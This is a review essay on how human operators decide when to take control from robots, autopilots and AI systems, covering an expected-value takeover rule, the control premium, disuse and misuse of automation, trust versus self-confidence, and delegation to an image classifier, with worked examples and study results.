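# Human bias and cognitive limits in deciding when to take control from autonomous systems

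## What a good decision about control would be

Many robots, vehicles and software agents can carry out a task by themselves while a person, called the operator, supervises and can take control. Someone must decide whether the operator or the machine controls each task, or the next part of it. This choice is called autonomy allocation. Psychologists and engineers have studied how operators make it since at least the 1980s. They often find that operators choose less well than they could, which can only be judged against a standard for a good choice.

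In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) had operators control a small wheeled robot in a simulated arena of 11 by 13.5 metres, using a laptop that showed a map and live video from the robot. The operator could click on a destination and let the robot find its own way there, or steer it with a joypad, and could switch between the two by pressing a button on the joypad. In one part of the arena, noise corrupted the robot's laser scanner, much as radiation might in a damaged reactor, and made its navigation worse. In another part, the operator had to look through ten cards and say whether the two solid shapes drawn on each were the same, which left little attention for steering.

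Clicking on the map and steering by joypad are two levels of autonomy, which are settings for how much the robot acts on its own decisions. The scale runs from teleoperation, where the human controls everything, to full autonomy. A takeover moves control from machine to human, and a handover moves it from human to machine. Only the operator can make either switch under human-initiative control, while the machine can also do so under mixed-initiative control. In the mixed-initiative version of this experiment, software could change who was driving when the robot made much less progress than an ideal planner would have.

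The same choice comes up with AI agents, programs that browse the web, write code and use other tools on a person's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. ("Operator" here has a narrower sense than usual, a user who does the planning and calls on the agent for help.) A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent or send it comments. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent may still have to ask before every action. The designer therefore decides in advance whether the user can take over.

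### The expected-value rule

Suppose the machine is in control of a task that consists of equal steps, each of which succeeds or fails. Let *h* be the human's success rate and *m* the machine's, *v* the value of a successful step, *e* the effort that each step costs the human, and *n* the number of steps remaining. Changing who is in control has a switching cost *c*, in time, effort or risk. Taking over is then the better choice if

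[(*h* − *m*) × *v* − *e*] × *n* > *c*

The term in square brackets is the net gain per step from human control. This gain recurs at every remaining step, while the switching cost applies only once, so a small gain per step can justify a takeover early in a task but not near the end.

If a robot succeeds on 90% of steps and the operator on 95%, and each success earns 10 points, the operator gains an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points per step over the robot. The operator's effort subtracts 0.2 points per step, which leaves a gain of 0.3. Switching control subtracts 3 points, which takes 10 steps to recover, so taking over raises the expected score only when more than 10 steps remain.

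Regret is the expected reward of the best choice minus that of the choice made. Each step has an expected value of 9 points with the robot in control and 9.3 with the operator in control (9.5 minus 0.2 for effort). Switching takes 3 points off the total.

| Steps remaining | Leave the robot in control | Take over | Better choice | Regret of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 43.5 | Leave | 1.5 |
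| 10 | 90 | 90 | Either | 0 |
| 20 | 180 | 183 | Take over | 3 |
| 30 | 270 | 276 | Take over | 6 |

An operator who leaves the robot alone with 30 steps to go loses 6 points out of a possible 276, about 2%. With 10 steps to go, neither taking control nor leaving the robot alone is wrong.

Small errors in estimating the success rates shift the threshold a lot. An operator who believes their own rate is 97% expects to gain 0.5 points per step and will take over whenever more than 6 steps remain. One who believes it is 92% expects effort to cancel the whole advantage, and so never takes over. Experience corrects such errors slowly, since even after 100 steps at the joypad the standard error on a success rate of 95% is about 2 percentage points.

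Conditions in the arena can shift the rates much further. If scanner noise lowered the robot's rate to 60%, human control would gain 3.3 points per step, and a takeover would make up for the switching penalty in a single step. If the card task lowered the operator's rate to 80% while the robot's stayed at 90%, the operator would lose 1.2 points per step relative to the robot. With the same switching penalty, handing control to the robot would then be worthwhile if at least three steps remained. A good operator in this arena would therefore switch control several times on one trip.

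Expected value is an established criterion for such decisions. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used it to give a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. Their rule takes more inputs than the robot example: each candidate's probabilities of missing a real failure and of raising a false alarm, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The extra inputs matter when some errors are worse than others, because a single success rate counts a wrong turn that wastes a minute the same as one that drops the robot down a shaft. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, and a rescue team with only one robot might well accept a lower average result in return for a smaller chance of losing it.

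### Attention, practice, responsibility and the wish to be in control

The operator in the worked example has nothing else to do. *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (Kirlik, 1991) analysed a simulated mission in which one person flew a scout helicopter and also typed commands to four other craft. The helicopter had an autopilot, but it could reach only 75% of the top speed of manual flight and burned more fuel. The experimenters expected crews to engage it before each spell of typing and fly by hand otherwise, but none of the five one-person crews did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to be on autopilot while typing than at other times.

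The likely reason is the time it took to switch. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and the typing it was meant to cover took only 5 to 15. Some commands were urgent, and delays in sending them made the crew more likely to lose a helicopter. Kirlik included these quantities in a Markov decision process, a model used to find the best action in each state of a system whose changes are partly random. Each state combined the current flight mode with whether a command needed typing.

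When manual flight earned 40% more than the autopilot and delay carried no penalty, the best strategy depended on how long the autopilot took to engage. If it took one second, the experimenters' strategy was best and earned 1.3 units per second. If it took more than seven seconds, the pilot did better to fly by hand throughout and let the scout coast to a stop during typing, which earned 1.1 units per second. When the penalty for each second of delay was five times what the autopilot earned in a second, switching to the autopilot for typing was worthwhile only if it engaged in a second or less.

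Kirlik concluded that the three crews who stayed with one mode may have acted appropriately. The evidence is indirect, because nobody could measure the true penalty for delay and a model of the best policy does not show how the crews reasoned. But a study that only counted how often people used the autopilot as intended would have recorded five failures out of five.

The rule also leaves out practice. The operator does not improve while the robot drives, and so will be less prepared when the scanner fails. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues give language learning as an example of a task that people may want to do themselves even if the agent could do all of it. They also argue for low autonomy in high-stakes expert work, where leaving the user out of decisions could raise questions of accountability and have legal consequences. A surgeon or pilot who has to answer for the result has a reason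 to stay in control that a success rate does not measure.

A wish to be in control can also affect the decision. In earlier work, Chiou and colleagues found that operators switched because the situation changed or performance dropped, but also to return to a level of autonomy they preferred. That preference could come from trust in the software or from a liking for being in charge. In a later experiment with 16 people, the software made about 3 switches per trial when only it could switch. Under human-initiative control, when only the operators could switch, the same people had made about 10 per trial and had taken longer to finish the course, averaging 418 seconds against 392. They had driven the human-initiative version seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the difference in speed. Practice explains less well why the number of switches had no correlation with performance,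 or why people who switched often under human-initiative control also did so under mixed-initiative control. Some of the switching probably had more to do with the person than with the task.

### Suboptimal by which goal

An analyst could put most of these considerations into the rule as numbers. Practice would raise the value of a step under human control, and a second task would lower it. A liking for control could also raise it, and an operator who drives for enjoyment would then not be making a mistake. A decision is therefore suboptimal only with respect to a stated goal, and a bias is a systematic departure, in one direction, from the choice that best serves that goal.

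Experimenters have to state the goal to their participants too. Chiou and colleagues told theirs to prioritise the cards over the driving, since otherwise some would have favoured one task and some the other. They also scored each trip as its duration plus 10 seconds per collision. A participant who thinks a collision is far worse than a 10-second delay will drive slowly and score poorly without making any error of judgement.

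*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) turns this point into a test for research. A study can attribute poor performance to bias only if a rational agent, given exactly what the participants saw, could have worked out the best response. Participants therefore need to know the possible actions and how the researchers will score their choices, and they need enough information to judge how likely each outcome is. The paper examines 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI assistance. In 39 of them, the researchers had concluded that human decisions fell short in some way, but only 10 of those 39 met the test in any condition. The other 29 may still be right about their participants, but their data cannot show whether the participants were biased or had guessed a different goal from the one the researchers had in mind.

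The same standard avoids judging a decision by hindsight. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a person who takes an umbrella because of the forecast. If the day stays dry, the decision was still not wrong, provided that taking the umbrella was the better choice given the information available. An operator who takes over with 30 steps to go and then hits a wall may likewise have made the right decision.

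### Disuse, misuse and three kinds of error

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for bad allocation of control. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and misuse is relying on it too much, which can include failing to monitor it. According to Chiou and colleagues, workers at Fukushima in 2011 drove robots entirely by hand because the industry did not trust the robots' various autonomous functions. Whether that was disuse in the strict sense depends on how well those functions would have worked amid the wreckage.

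Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. If a fault occurs in one case in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal cases, about ten out of every eleven alarms will be false, and people learn to ignore them. A third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

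Researchers who study AI advice now mostly use the terms under-reliance and over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to definitions that score each case as right or wrong, because a choice between two nearly equal options then counts as much as one where an option is far better. They instead measure the loss in payoff, as regret does.

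Guo and colleagues also split the loss into two parts, one from following the machine too often or too seldom and one from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose an operator oversees two errands of five steps each, both of which start with the robot in control, and scanner noise has cut its success rate on one of them to 60%. The best policy is to take over on the noisy errand, which gains 13.5 points, and to leave the clear one alone, where a takeover would lose 1.5. An operator who does the reverse takes over just as often as the ideal operator, so the whole regret of 15 points comes from taking over on the wrong errand.

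The terms disuse and misuse describe which way a choice went wrong, but not why. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) identified three causes. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't notice that both manual and automatic control are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how well the human or the machine would do. In an action error, which later work calls an intent error, the operator knowingly picks the option with the worse expected outcome.

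Suppose that 30 steps remain and the operator leaves the robot in control, for a regret of 6 points. The operator may not have thought of driving by hand. Or they may have put their own success rate at 91%, which made staying out look correct. Or they may have known all the figures and preferred to sit back. The behaviour and the loss are the same in all three cases, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by finding out what the operator believed. A prompt deals with the first case and accurate feedback with the second, but neither helps with the third.

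Intent errors can also lead people to take control. An operator who knows the figures and still takes the joypad with five steps left gives up 1.5 points. This is a control premium, the expected reward a person gives up to keep control. Beck's group later produced intent errors in the laboratory. These errors are difficult for designers to address because a more reliable machine and better information about it need not remove them. Appraisal errors come from people's beliefs about their own skill as well as about the machine. Lack of attention contributes to both recognition and appraisal errors, since a busy operator may overlook the choice or make it using an out-of-date estimate. No display shows the success rates in the rule, so operators have to infer them from what they watch, and one who learns slowly can keep making the same appraisal error long after evidence against it is available.

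## Keeping control despite knowing the machine does better

Experimenters can distinguish a liking for control from overconfidence in one's own skill by showing people how well they and the machine have done, then asking them which to rely on. Psychologists working with the US Army did this in a series of experiments on spotting camouflaged soldiers.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the early experiments, in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a soldier. Students decided whether one was there before seeing the verdict of a "contrast detector", a computer routine that looked for signs of a human being. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria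 coupons per correct decision. Among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% chose their own. In a similar experiment by another team, the aid had made half as many errors as the students, and 67% still preferred to rely on themselves.

Keeping control cost students little money. A student who got 20% of slides wrong, and whose detector got 10% wrong, would have given up an average of 50 cents by keeping control.

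Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007), in *Automation Usage Decisions*, used the same kind of task to separate the two explanations. After 200 training trials, operators chose between their own judgement and the device. Some learned how many errors they and the device had made, which should correct a wrong estimate of who was better. Some also received scenario training meant to reduce intent errors.

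| What operators received | Disuse |
|---|---|
| Neither feedback nor scenario training | 84% |
| Both error counts | 55% |
| Both error counts and scenario training | 29% |

If the error counts removed every appraisal error, misjudgement accounts for 29 of the 84 percentage points and intent errors for the other 55. But people can accept a score and still doubt that it predicts the next ten slides, perhaps because they felt they were improving. In one of the earlier experiments, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. So the 55% is best treated as an upper limit on intent errors. The further drop, from 55% to 29%, is harder to attribute to misjudgement because both groups had the same information about who had done better.

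Haste does not seem to explain the remaining errors either. *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2015), a thesis Beck supervised, simulated the decisions soldiers make about whether to fire. Some operators could rely on a machine that never made a mistake. They answered faster than unaided operators when they chose correctly whether to use it, but more slowly when they chose wrongly. Offering three or six credit points for correct decisions, instead of none, made no significant difference.

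These results depend on when people see the machine's answer. In the experiments with 81% disuse, students committed themselves before seeing the detector's answer. When Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the detector's answer first, they were wrong on 27% of the slides it got wrong, but on only 13% of those it got right. They were then more likely to err by following the machine than by ignoring it. People can evidently be reluctant to stake a reward on a machine and still readily accept its suggestions.

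### The price of control

A single decision to keep control rather than give it to a machine shows that control was worth at least what it cost, but not how much more the person would have paid. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) varied the price. They analysed the decisions of 50 people, who first spent 120 trials choosing between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block of 60 trials, a correct choice won £10 and a wrong one won nothing. In the other, a correct choice lost nothing and a wrong one lost £10. The experimenters asked participants to work out what rules, if any, made some shapes better than others, but there were none, and everyone was right half the time.

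Participants then faced another 120 pairs, but could pass each choice to an "artificial advisor", an algorithm whose success rate and fee were shown on screen. After its fee, the advisor was worth more than the participant's own choice on half the trials and less on the other half. Someone who cared only about money would have delegated half the time, but participants did so on 29% of trials. They failed to delegate on about 47% of the trials where delegation paid, and delegated on about 5% of the trials where it did not. These decisions cost them an average of about 70 pence per trial.

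Random error alone would not produce such lopsided mistakes. If participants guessed on some trials and chose correctly on the rest, half of their guesses would be wrong whether or not the advisor was the better option, so the two error rates would be equal. For example, if the rate of wrong delegation were 5%, participants would be guessing on 10% of trials, and the rate of failing to delegate would also be 5%.

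On average, the good advisors were as much better than the participants as the bad ones were worse. The advisors' average value on gain trials was £5, the same as the participant's own choice, with half of the advisors above that figure and half below. The loss trials had the same balance. This matters because people also make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so participants could have misjudged the good advisors more often if those had been only slightly better than them and the bad ones much worse.

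Overconfidence is a more serious alternative explanation, since it would push all the errors in one direction. Nobody told participants that their own success rate was 50%. They saw the outcomes of only their first 120 choices, and at the end they estimated their accuracy at 57% on average. Someone who believed this would value their own choice at £5.70 and would have reason to turn down an advisor worth £5.50. When the researchers used each person's own estimate instead of the true rate, failures to delegate fell only to about 43%, and wrong delegations rose to about 8%.

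The researchers also estimated each person's break-even point, the advisor value at which they were as likely to delegate as not. On gain trials it averaged £8.15, which was £2.50 more than participants thought their own choice was worth. This control premium was a quarter of the prize. The premium on loss trials was £3.53, but this figure is less reliable. The estimated break-even points there had a standard deviation of £7.23, too large for all of them to lie within the £10 range of offers, so some must be extrapolations for people who delegated almost always or almost never.

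The size of the premium is also uncertain because Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the fee inconsistently. In one passage, participants pay it only if the advisor chooses correctly, but in the worked calculation they always pay it. On a gain trial, an advisor with 90% accuracy and a £5 fee is worth £4.50 under the first rule and £4 under the second. An advisor is never worth less under the first rule, so participants who understood the fee that way turned down even better offers than the analysis assumed. The inconsistency therefore cannot explain the premium, though it may have made the measured premium too small.

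To find out whether people knew what they were giving up, the experimenters asked how often they had chosen well between delegating and keeping control. The average estimate was close to the true figure, a little under three quarters of the time. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew they were losing money by keeping control, but the evidence is only indirect. People can know that about a quarter of their decisions were wrong without knowing which ones, or that nearly all the mistakes were in the same direction. Individuals' estimates also correlated only modestly with their actual performance, at 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains.

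Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found that people preferred to keep control in a task where they had some knowledge of their own ability. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own stated beliefs, betting on themselves would have earned them the most in 56.4% of choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

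An earlier working paper with the same title (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) gives reason to treat the gap between those percentages with care. In that version, the 64.9% comes from a separate group of 22 students who never stated any beliefs. The other 86 saw their own estimates on the screen while choosing, and bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, compared with the 56.3% that their estimates implied. Comparing people with their own beliefs therefore gives a gap of only 3.6 percentage points. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the estimates discouraged people from openly choosing the worse bet, which would make this smaller gap an underestimate.

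The pattern of the students' choices is more persuasive than the size of the gap. When a student's two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, against an implied 53.8%. When the estimates differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. Among students who never knowingly took the worse bet, 26 faced an exact tie at least once, and 19 of those chose themselves in every tie. Neither bet was better in a tie, so these 19 made no error, but they did show a preference for betting on themselves.

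Most students did not pay for control. Sixty-nine students made choices consistent with putting a fixed price on control. By the stricter of two calculations, that price was zero for 45 of them, while 18 gave up money to keep control and 6 gave up money to avoid it.

### What a premium does to a takeover

In the earlier worked example, an operator who takes over loses 3 points and gains 0.3 for each remaining step. If the operator also values being in control at 0.1 points per step, the gain rises to 0.4 and the break-even point falls from 10 steps to 7.5. The operator will then take over with eight or nine steps left, even though this lowers the expected score.

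The premiums in the experiments were larger than this. The average in the 2012 paper by Owens and colleagues was equivalent to 3 to 6 percentage points of success, or 0.3 to 0.6 points per step when a success is worth 10. The premium in the shapes experiment was a quarter of the prize, which would be 2.5 points per step. The table applies these premiums to the original example and to the case where the card task distracts the operator, who then does 1.2 points per step worse than the robot and should hand over control.

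| Value of control per step | Takeover breaks even at | Handover by distracted operator breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | 2.5 steps |
| 0.1 | 7.5 steps | 2.7 steps |
| 0.6 | 3.3 steps | 5 steps |
| 2.5 | 1.1 steps | Never |

A small preference for control changes only close decisions, where a mistake does little harm. With a premium of 2.5, the distracted operator would never let go of the joypad, however long the trip. The larger values may not carry over to driving, because participants in these experiments paid for single decisions, and nobody has shown that they would pay the same again for each of the next 30 steps. If the operator instead gets a fixed 1 point of satisfaction from taking over, a takeover breaks even at 6.7 steps and the preference hardly matters on a long trip.

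### Machines, rivals and blame

People might keep control because they dislike machines, not because they value control. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in *Putting a human in the loop* by asking 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to forecast how American pupils had done in a maths test. Each participant chose between a statistical model's forecasts and another person's, so the participant's own ability was not part of the choice. They knew that both sets of forecasts were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Participants picked the model 66% of the time when the chosen forecast was final, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

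A general dislike of machines would have produced the opposite result. The wording may have made the model slightly more appealing, since the instructions attributed it to "thoughtful analysts" while the human forecasts came from other study participants. But wording alone is unlikely to have turned a strong aversion into a two-to-one preference. The extra 7 points suggest that people are more willing to use a machine if they keep a say in the result.

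The participants' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, and they were less likely to correct forecasts with larger errors than those with smaller ones. They received no feedback, so they may well have thought they were helping. Unlike the students who turned down a detector they knew to be better, they did not necessarily make intent errors.

How much people value having a say also depends on what is being decided. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with about 210 people each. Participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert, which varied in how good an outcome they offered and in whether the participant could approve the decision. In an imagined investment, the promised return (3% or 21%) explained 20% to 26% of the variation in preferences for each adviser, and the right of approval explained 1% to 2%. When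 participants invested a real £1, the right of approval had no detectable effect. But when the choice concerned a romantic date, the right of approval explained 13% to 15% of the variation, more than the accuracy of the match did.

Participants showed no significant preference for the human in either investment experiment and only a slight one in the dating experiment. This agrees with the Zurich result that machines as such are not the main problem. It is less clear why control mattered so little when real money was involved, given that the promised profits differed by only 18 pence. One possible reason is that participants could only accept or reject a trade someone else had picked, which people may value less than choosing the investment themselves.

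In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) measured how much people value making a choice when it cannot improve their outcome. They first adjusted one of two lotteries until the participant found both equally attractive. They then asked whether the participant would pay various prices to choose between the lotteries rather than let another participant choose. Because the lotteries were equally attractive, someone who cared only about the result had no reason to pay. The 1,422 people in the analysis paid 67 points on average, about 5% of the expected winnings.

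This method avoids a weakness of the earlier ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured people's beliefs and treated whatever those beliefs did not explain as a preference for control. Their measure of that preference therefore includes any error in measuring the beliefs, and a single estimate of one's accuracy at the end of an experiment is unlikely to be exact. Freundt and colleagues suggest that such problems help explain why their premium is smaller than the one Owens and colleagues reported.

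The average also doesn't show that some people would rather not choose. About 54% paid to make the choice themselves, 27% paid to have somebody else make it, and 19% were indifferent. An operator who would rather not choose might leave a failing robot in control to avoid the decision. That would also be an intent error, but it would lead to misuse instead of disuse.

In another version of the experiment, a coin toss replaced the other person, and the average premium halved to 33 points. Among the participants whose choices were most consistent, the premium was no longer distinguishable from zero. People may therefore keep control partly to avoid being subject to another person's decisions, a concern that might not apply in the same way to a machine. However, a coin, unlike a capable machine, has no skill, and the largest premiums came from the shapes experiment, where the advisors were algorithms.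 It is still unclear whether people mind handing control to a capable machine more or less than to a person.

People may also keep control because they are competing with the machine. In *Effects of Human-Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) named this effect after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. They told operators how many errors the human and the machine had made. Some operators then chose between their own performance and the machine's, and others between another person's and the machine's. Disuse of the machine was higher among those whose own performance was at stake. This is further evidence against a simple dislike of machines, which would have affected both groups. But pride, rivalry and a liking for control would all be stronger in people judging their own performance,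 so the experiment does not show which was responsible.

The reasons students wrote down in one of the army experiments suggest that rivalry does not fully explain why they relied on themselves. Some felt a moral obligation to do so, and one wrote that it seemed more "fair" for the coupons to depend on their own performance. About 44% of those paired with a human aid gave reasons of this kind, compared with 17% of those paired with a machine, so wanting to earn one's own reward is evidently not specific to automation. Among students who learned that they and the aid had made about equally many errors, 71% wrote that switching would bring no gain. They were right, and they settled the tie in their own favor, as happened with most ties in the quiz experiment.

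The experiments provide little evidence about how fear of blame affects the decision to take control. An operator who expects to answer for any accident may want control, while one who hopes to share the responsibility may prefer to leave the machine in charge. In the shapes experiment, participants delegated equally often on gain and loss trials, although they should have delegated more on loss trials if they mainly wanted to avoid regretting their own bad choices. But they were playing for their own money and had no supervisor, passenger or court to face. The experiment shows that people can want control without any fear of blame, but it is weak evidence of how much blame affects the decision in a hospital or a cockpit.

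### When a preference is also a bias

People who knowingly give up money for control might not be making a mistake. A participant who gives up £2.50 to choose a shape gets the choice in return, just as someone who buys a cinema ticket gets to see a film. Owens and colleagues accept that people are worse off when they lose money through mistaken beliefs, but doubt that this is true when they lose it through a preference for control.

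The objection holds when only the operator is worse off, as when someone drives their own robot for pleasure, but not when other people are harmed. Suppose that the distracted operator, who succeeds 80% of the time against the robot's 90%, keeps control for the last 20 steps of a search for survivors. The extra failures lose the search 20 points, or a net 17, since handing over would have lost 3. The operator's enjoyment of driving does not make up for the survivors' loss. A regular tendency to keep control is therefore a bias relative to the goal of finding survivors, even if the operator knows the figures and is content with the choice.

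There is some evidence that people keep control at others' expense. In an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss, participants acting as managers could pass a decision to a subordinate. They kept their authority even when it cost them money, and often both sides ended up worse off. In the main experiments on the control premium, however, participants paid for control out of their own earnings. An operator who works for somebody else may pay nothing for control and so could be more tempted to keep it, although a sense of duty towards the people affected could have the opposite effect.

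Even when only their own payoff is at stake, operators who knowingly keep control do not always have a settled preference for it. Scenario training almost halved disuse among operators who already knew the error counts, which would be surprising if most of them had firmly decided that control was worth the loss. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, while others may have worked out which answer the experimenters expected. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that people value choosing because it usually gets them things that suit them, and keep valuing it when it does not. Someone who notices this in themselves might decide to hand over control more often, but might still enjoy having it.

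Freundt and colleagues note that their method measures how much people want to choose once someone has offered them the choice, and that the same people might be better off if another person had picked a lottery for them without ever offering it. Likewise, an operator's reluctance to hand over a joypad may not predict well how they would feel about a robot that came without one.

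## Misjudging one's own ability and the machine's

An operator who attaches no value to being in control can still take it at the wrong moment by misjudging their own ability or the machine's. In the worked example, an operator who believes they succeed on 95% of steps and the robot on 90% takes over whenever more than 10 steps remain. If their true success rate is 91%, they lose 3 points by switching and another 0.1 points per step after accounting for effort. The total loss therefore grows with the length of the trip, from 4.1 points with 11 steps left to 6 points with 30.

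Misjudging the robot's success rate can cause the same loss. If the operator actually succeeds on 95% of steps but the robot succeeds on 94%, the operator again loses 0.1 points per step by taking over. The decision depends on the difference between the two rates, so an operator who is wrong about both can still choose correctly, as in the third row of this table for a trip with 30 steps left.

| Operator's true rate | Robot's true rate | Operator's beliefs (self, robot) | Choice | Regret |
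|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 90% | 95%, 90% | Take over | 6 |
| 95% | 94% | 95%, 90% | Take over | 6 |
| 91% | 86% | 95%, 90% | Take over | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | 95%, 95% | Leave | 21 |

### Trust and self-confidence

Psychologists call an operator's belief about the machine's ability "trust" and their belief about their own ability "self-confidence". In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) asked operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate their trust in its three automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Operators could use the controllers or take over manually. A time-series model based on these ratings and each operator's standing preference for automatic or manual control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. The model also described operators' behaviour in a further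 experiment with different faults.

Lee and his adviser Neville Moray published this work in 1992 and 1994. The 1994 paper supports the rule that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse is true. De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) found the same in a route-planning task. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which cites both results, argues that researchers should not treat trust and self-confidence as independent, because self-confidence is closely tied to real ability. For instance, a skilled driver may notice a robot's mistakes sooner.

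The simple rule leaves out effort and the losses from switching control. An operator in the worked example who followed it would take over with two steps left and lose 2.4 points, even if they knew both success rates exactly. It is hard to tell whether people ignore these factors, because a trust rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean the person expects the machine to succeed 70% of the time. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers have to infer it.

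Depending on something may also lead people to trust it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites an early suggestion by Thomas Sheridan that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to. Patton's three experiments again linked automation use to the gap between trust and self-confidence. In one, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. Making the work harder changed neither their self-confidence nor how much they used the automation. In another, where participants looked for hostile ships, automation use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. Operators may therefore keep the same division of work between themselves and the automation when a task becomes moderately harder, because they don't notice that their own performance has dropped.

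FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a team tried in 2021 to repeat a related pasteuriser experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) and got inconsistent results. That experiment concerned trust and human intervention, so the inconsistent results do not directly contradict the rule about trust and self-confidence, which Patton's newer results support.

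### Knowing which images one can classify

A link between beliefs and choices does not show whether the beliefs are correct. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared people's decisions to delegate with the actual difficulty of each case. They recruited 449 online workers to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, with ten possible labels for each photograph and 5 cents for each correct answer. The AI, an image classifier called GoogLeNet Inception v3, classified 77 of the 100 correctly.

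One group classified every photograph alone and got 71.7% right on average. People in a second group could press a button to hand any photograph to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was but never saw its answers, and a correct answer earned them the same whether it was theirs or the AI's. This group got 74.0% right, which was not significantly better than the first group and was worse than the 77% they would have got by handing every photograph to the AI.

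The researchers then reversed the roles. The AI estimated its chance of being right about each photograph. Using the answers of a third group, the researchers calculated how accurate the pairs of person and AI would have been if the AI had handed the person every photograph for which this estimate was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. Accuracy would have risen to 87.0%, and only 3 of the 146 pairs would have done worse than the AI alone. The highest possible accuracy was 89.9%, which would require getting every photograph right that either member of the pair could.

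People and the AI made different mistakes, so delegating well could raise scores considerably. The averages imply that the AI was right on about 64% of the photographs that people got wrong, while people were right on 13 of the 23 that the AI got wrong. People only needed to keep the photographs they could classify and delegate the rest, since delegating one they would get wrong could not reduce their score. They could do this without knowing which photographs the AI would find difficult, but they needed metaknowledge, which is knowing which tasks one can and cannot do.

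People showed some metaknowledge on the easier photographs. According to the study's regression, about 16% of people delegated a photograph that 75% of the first group had classified correctly, and 2% delegated one that everybody had got right. But for the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% had got right, delegation was unrelated to difficulty. About 17% of people delegated a photograph that 20% could classify, and about 19% delegated one that 60% could. If people had known exactly which photographs they couldn't classify, those figures would have been 80% and 40%.

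### Why a better rule helped so little

People may also have delegated poorly because they had not thought of a good rule or did not want to use the AI. In a second study, Fügener and colleagues tested these explanations with 453 new participants, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Some received no further help. Others were advised to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. For the rest, software automatically delegated every photograph rated below 4.

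| Condition | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The rule was reasonable, since people without advice were right on 87% of the photographs they kept at certainty 4, but on only 68%, 52% and 43% of those they kept at certainty 3, 2 and 1. Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which just reached significance. Neither group did detectably better than the AI alone.

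Dividing the gain in accuracy by the increase in delegation roughly measures how well people chose the extra photographs. Every 100 additional photographs handed over produced 9 more correct answers when the rule was explained and 13 more when it was enforced. If people had handed over only photographs they would have got wrong, the figure would have been about 64. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the rule corrected how often people delegated but did much less to improve their choice of when to delegate.

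Dislike of the AI explains these results poorly. People who received the advice delegated about as much as those who had no choice, so most of them seem to have followed it willingly. In every condition, people delegated more of the photographs they felt less sure about. But their certainty hardly varied with difficulty on the harder photographs. It averaged about 2.8 for photographs that 20% of people could classify correctly and 2.9 for those that 60% could. On the easier photographs, it rose from 3.0 to 3.9 as accuracy went from 75% to 100%.

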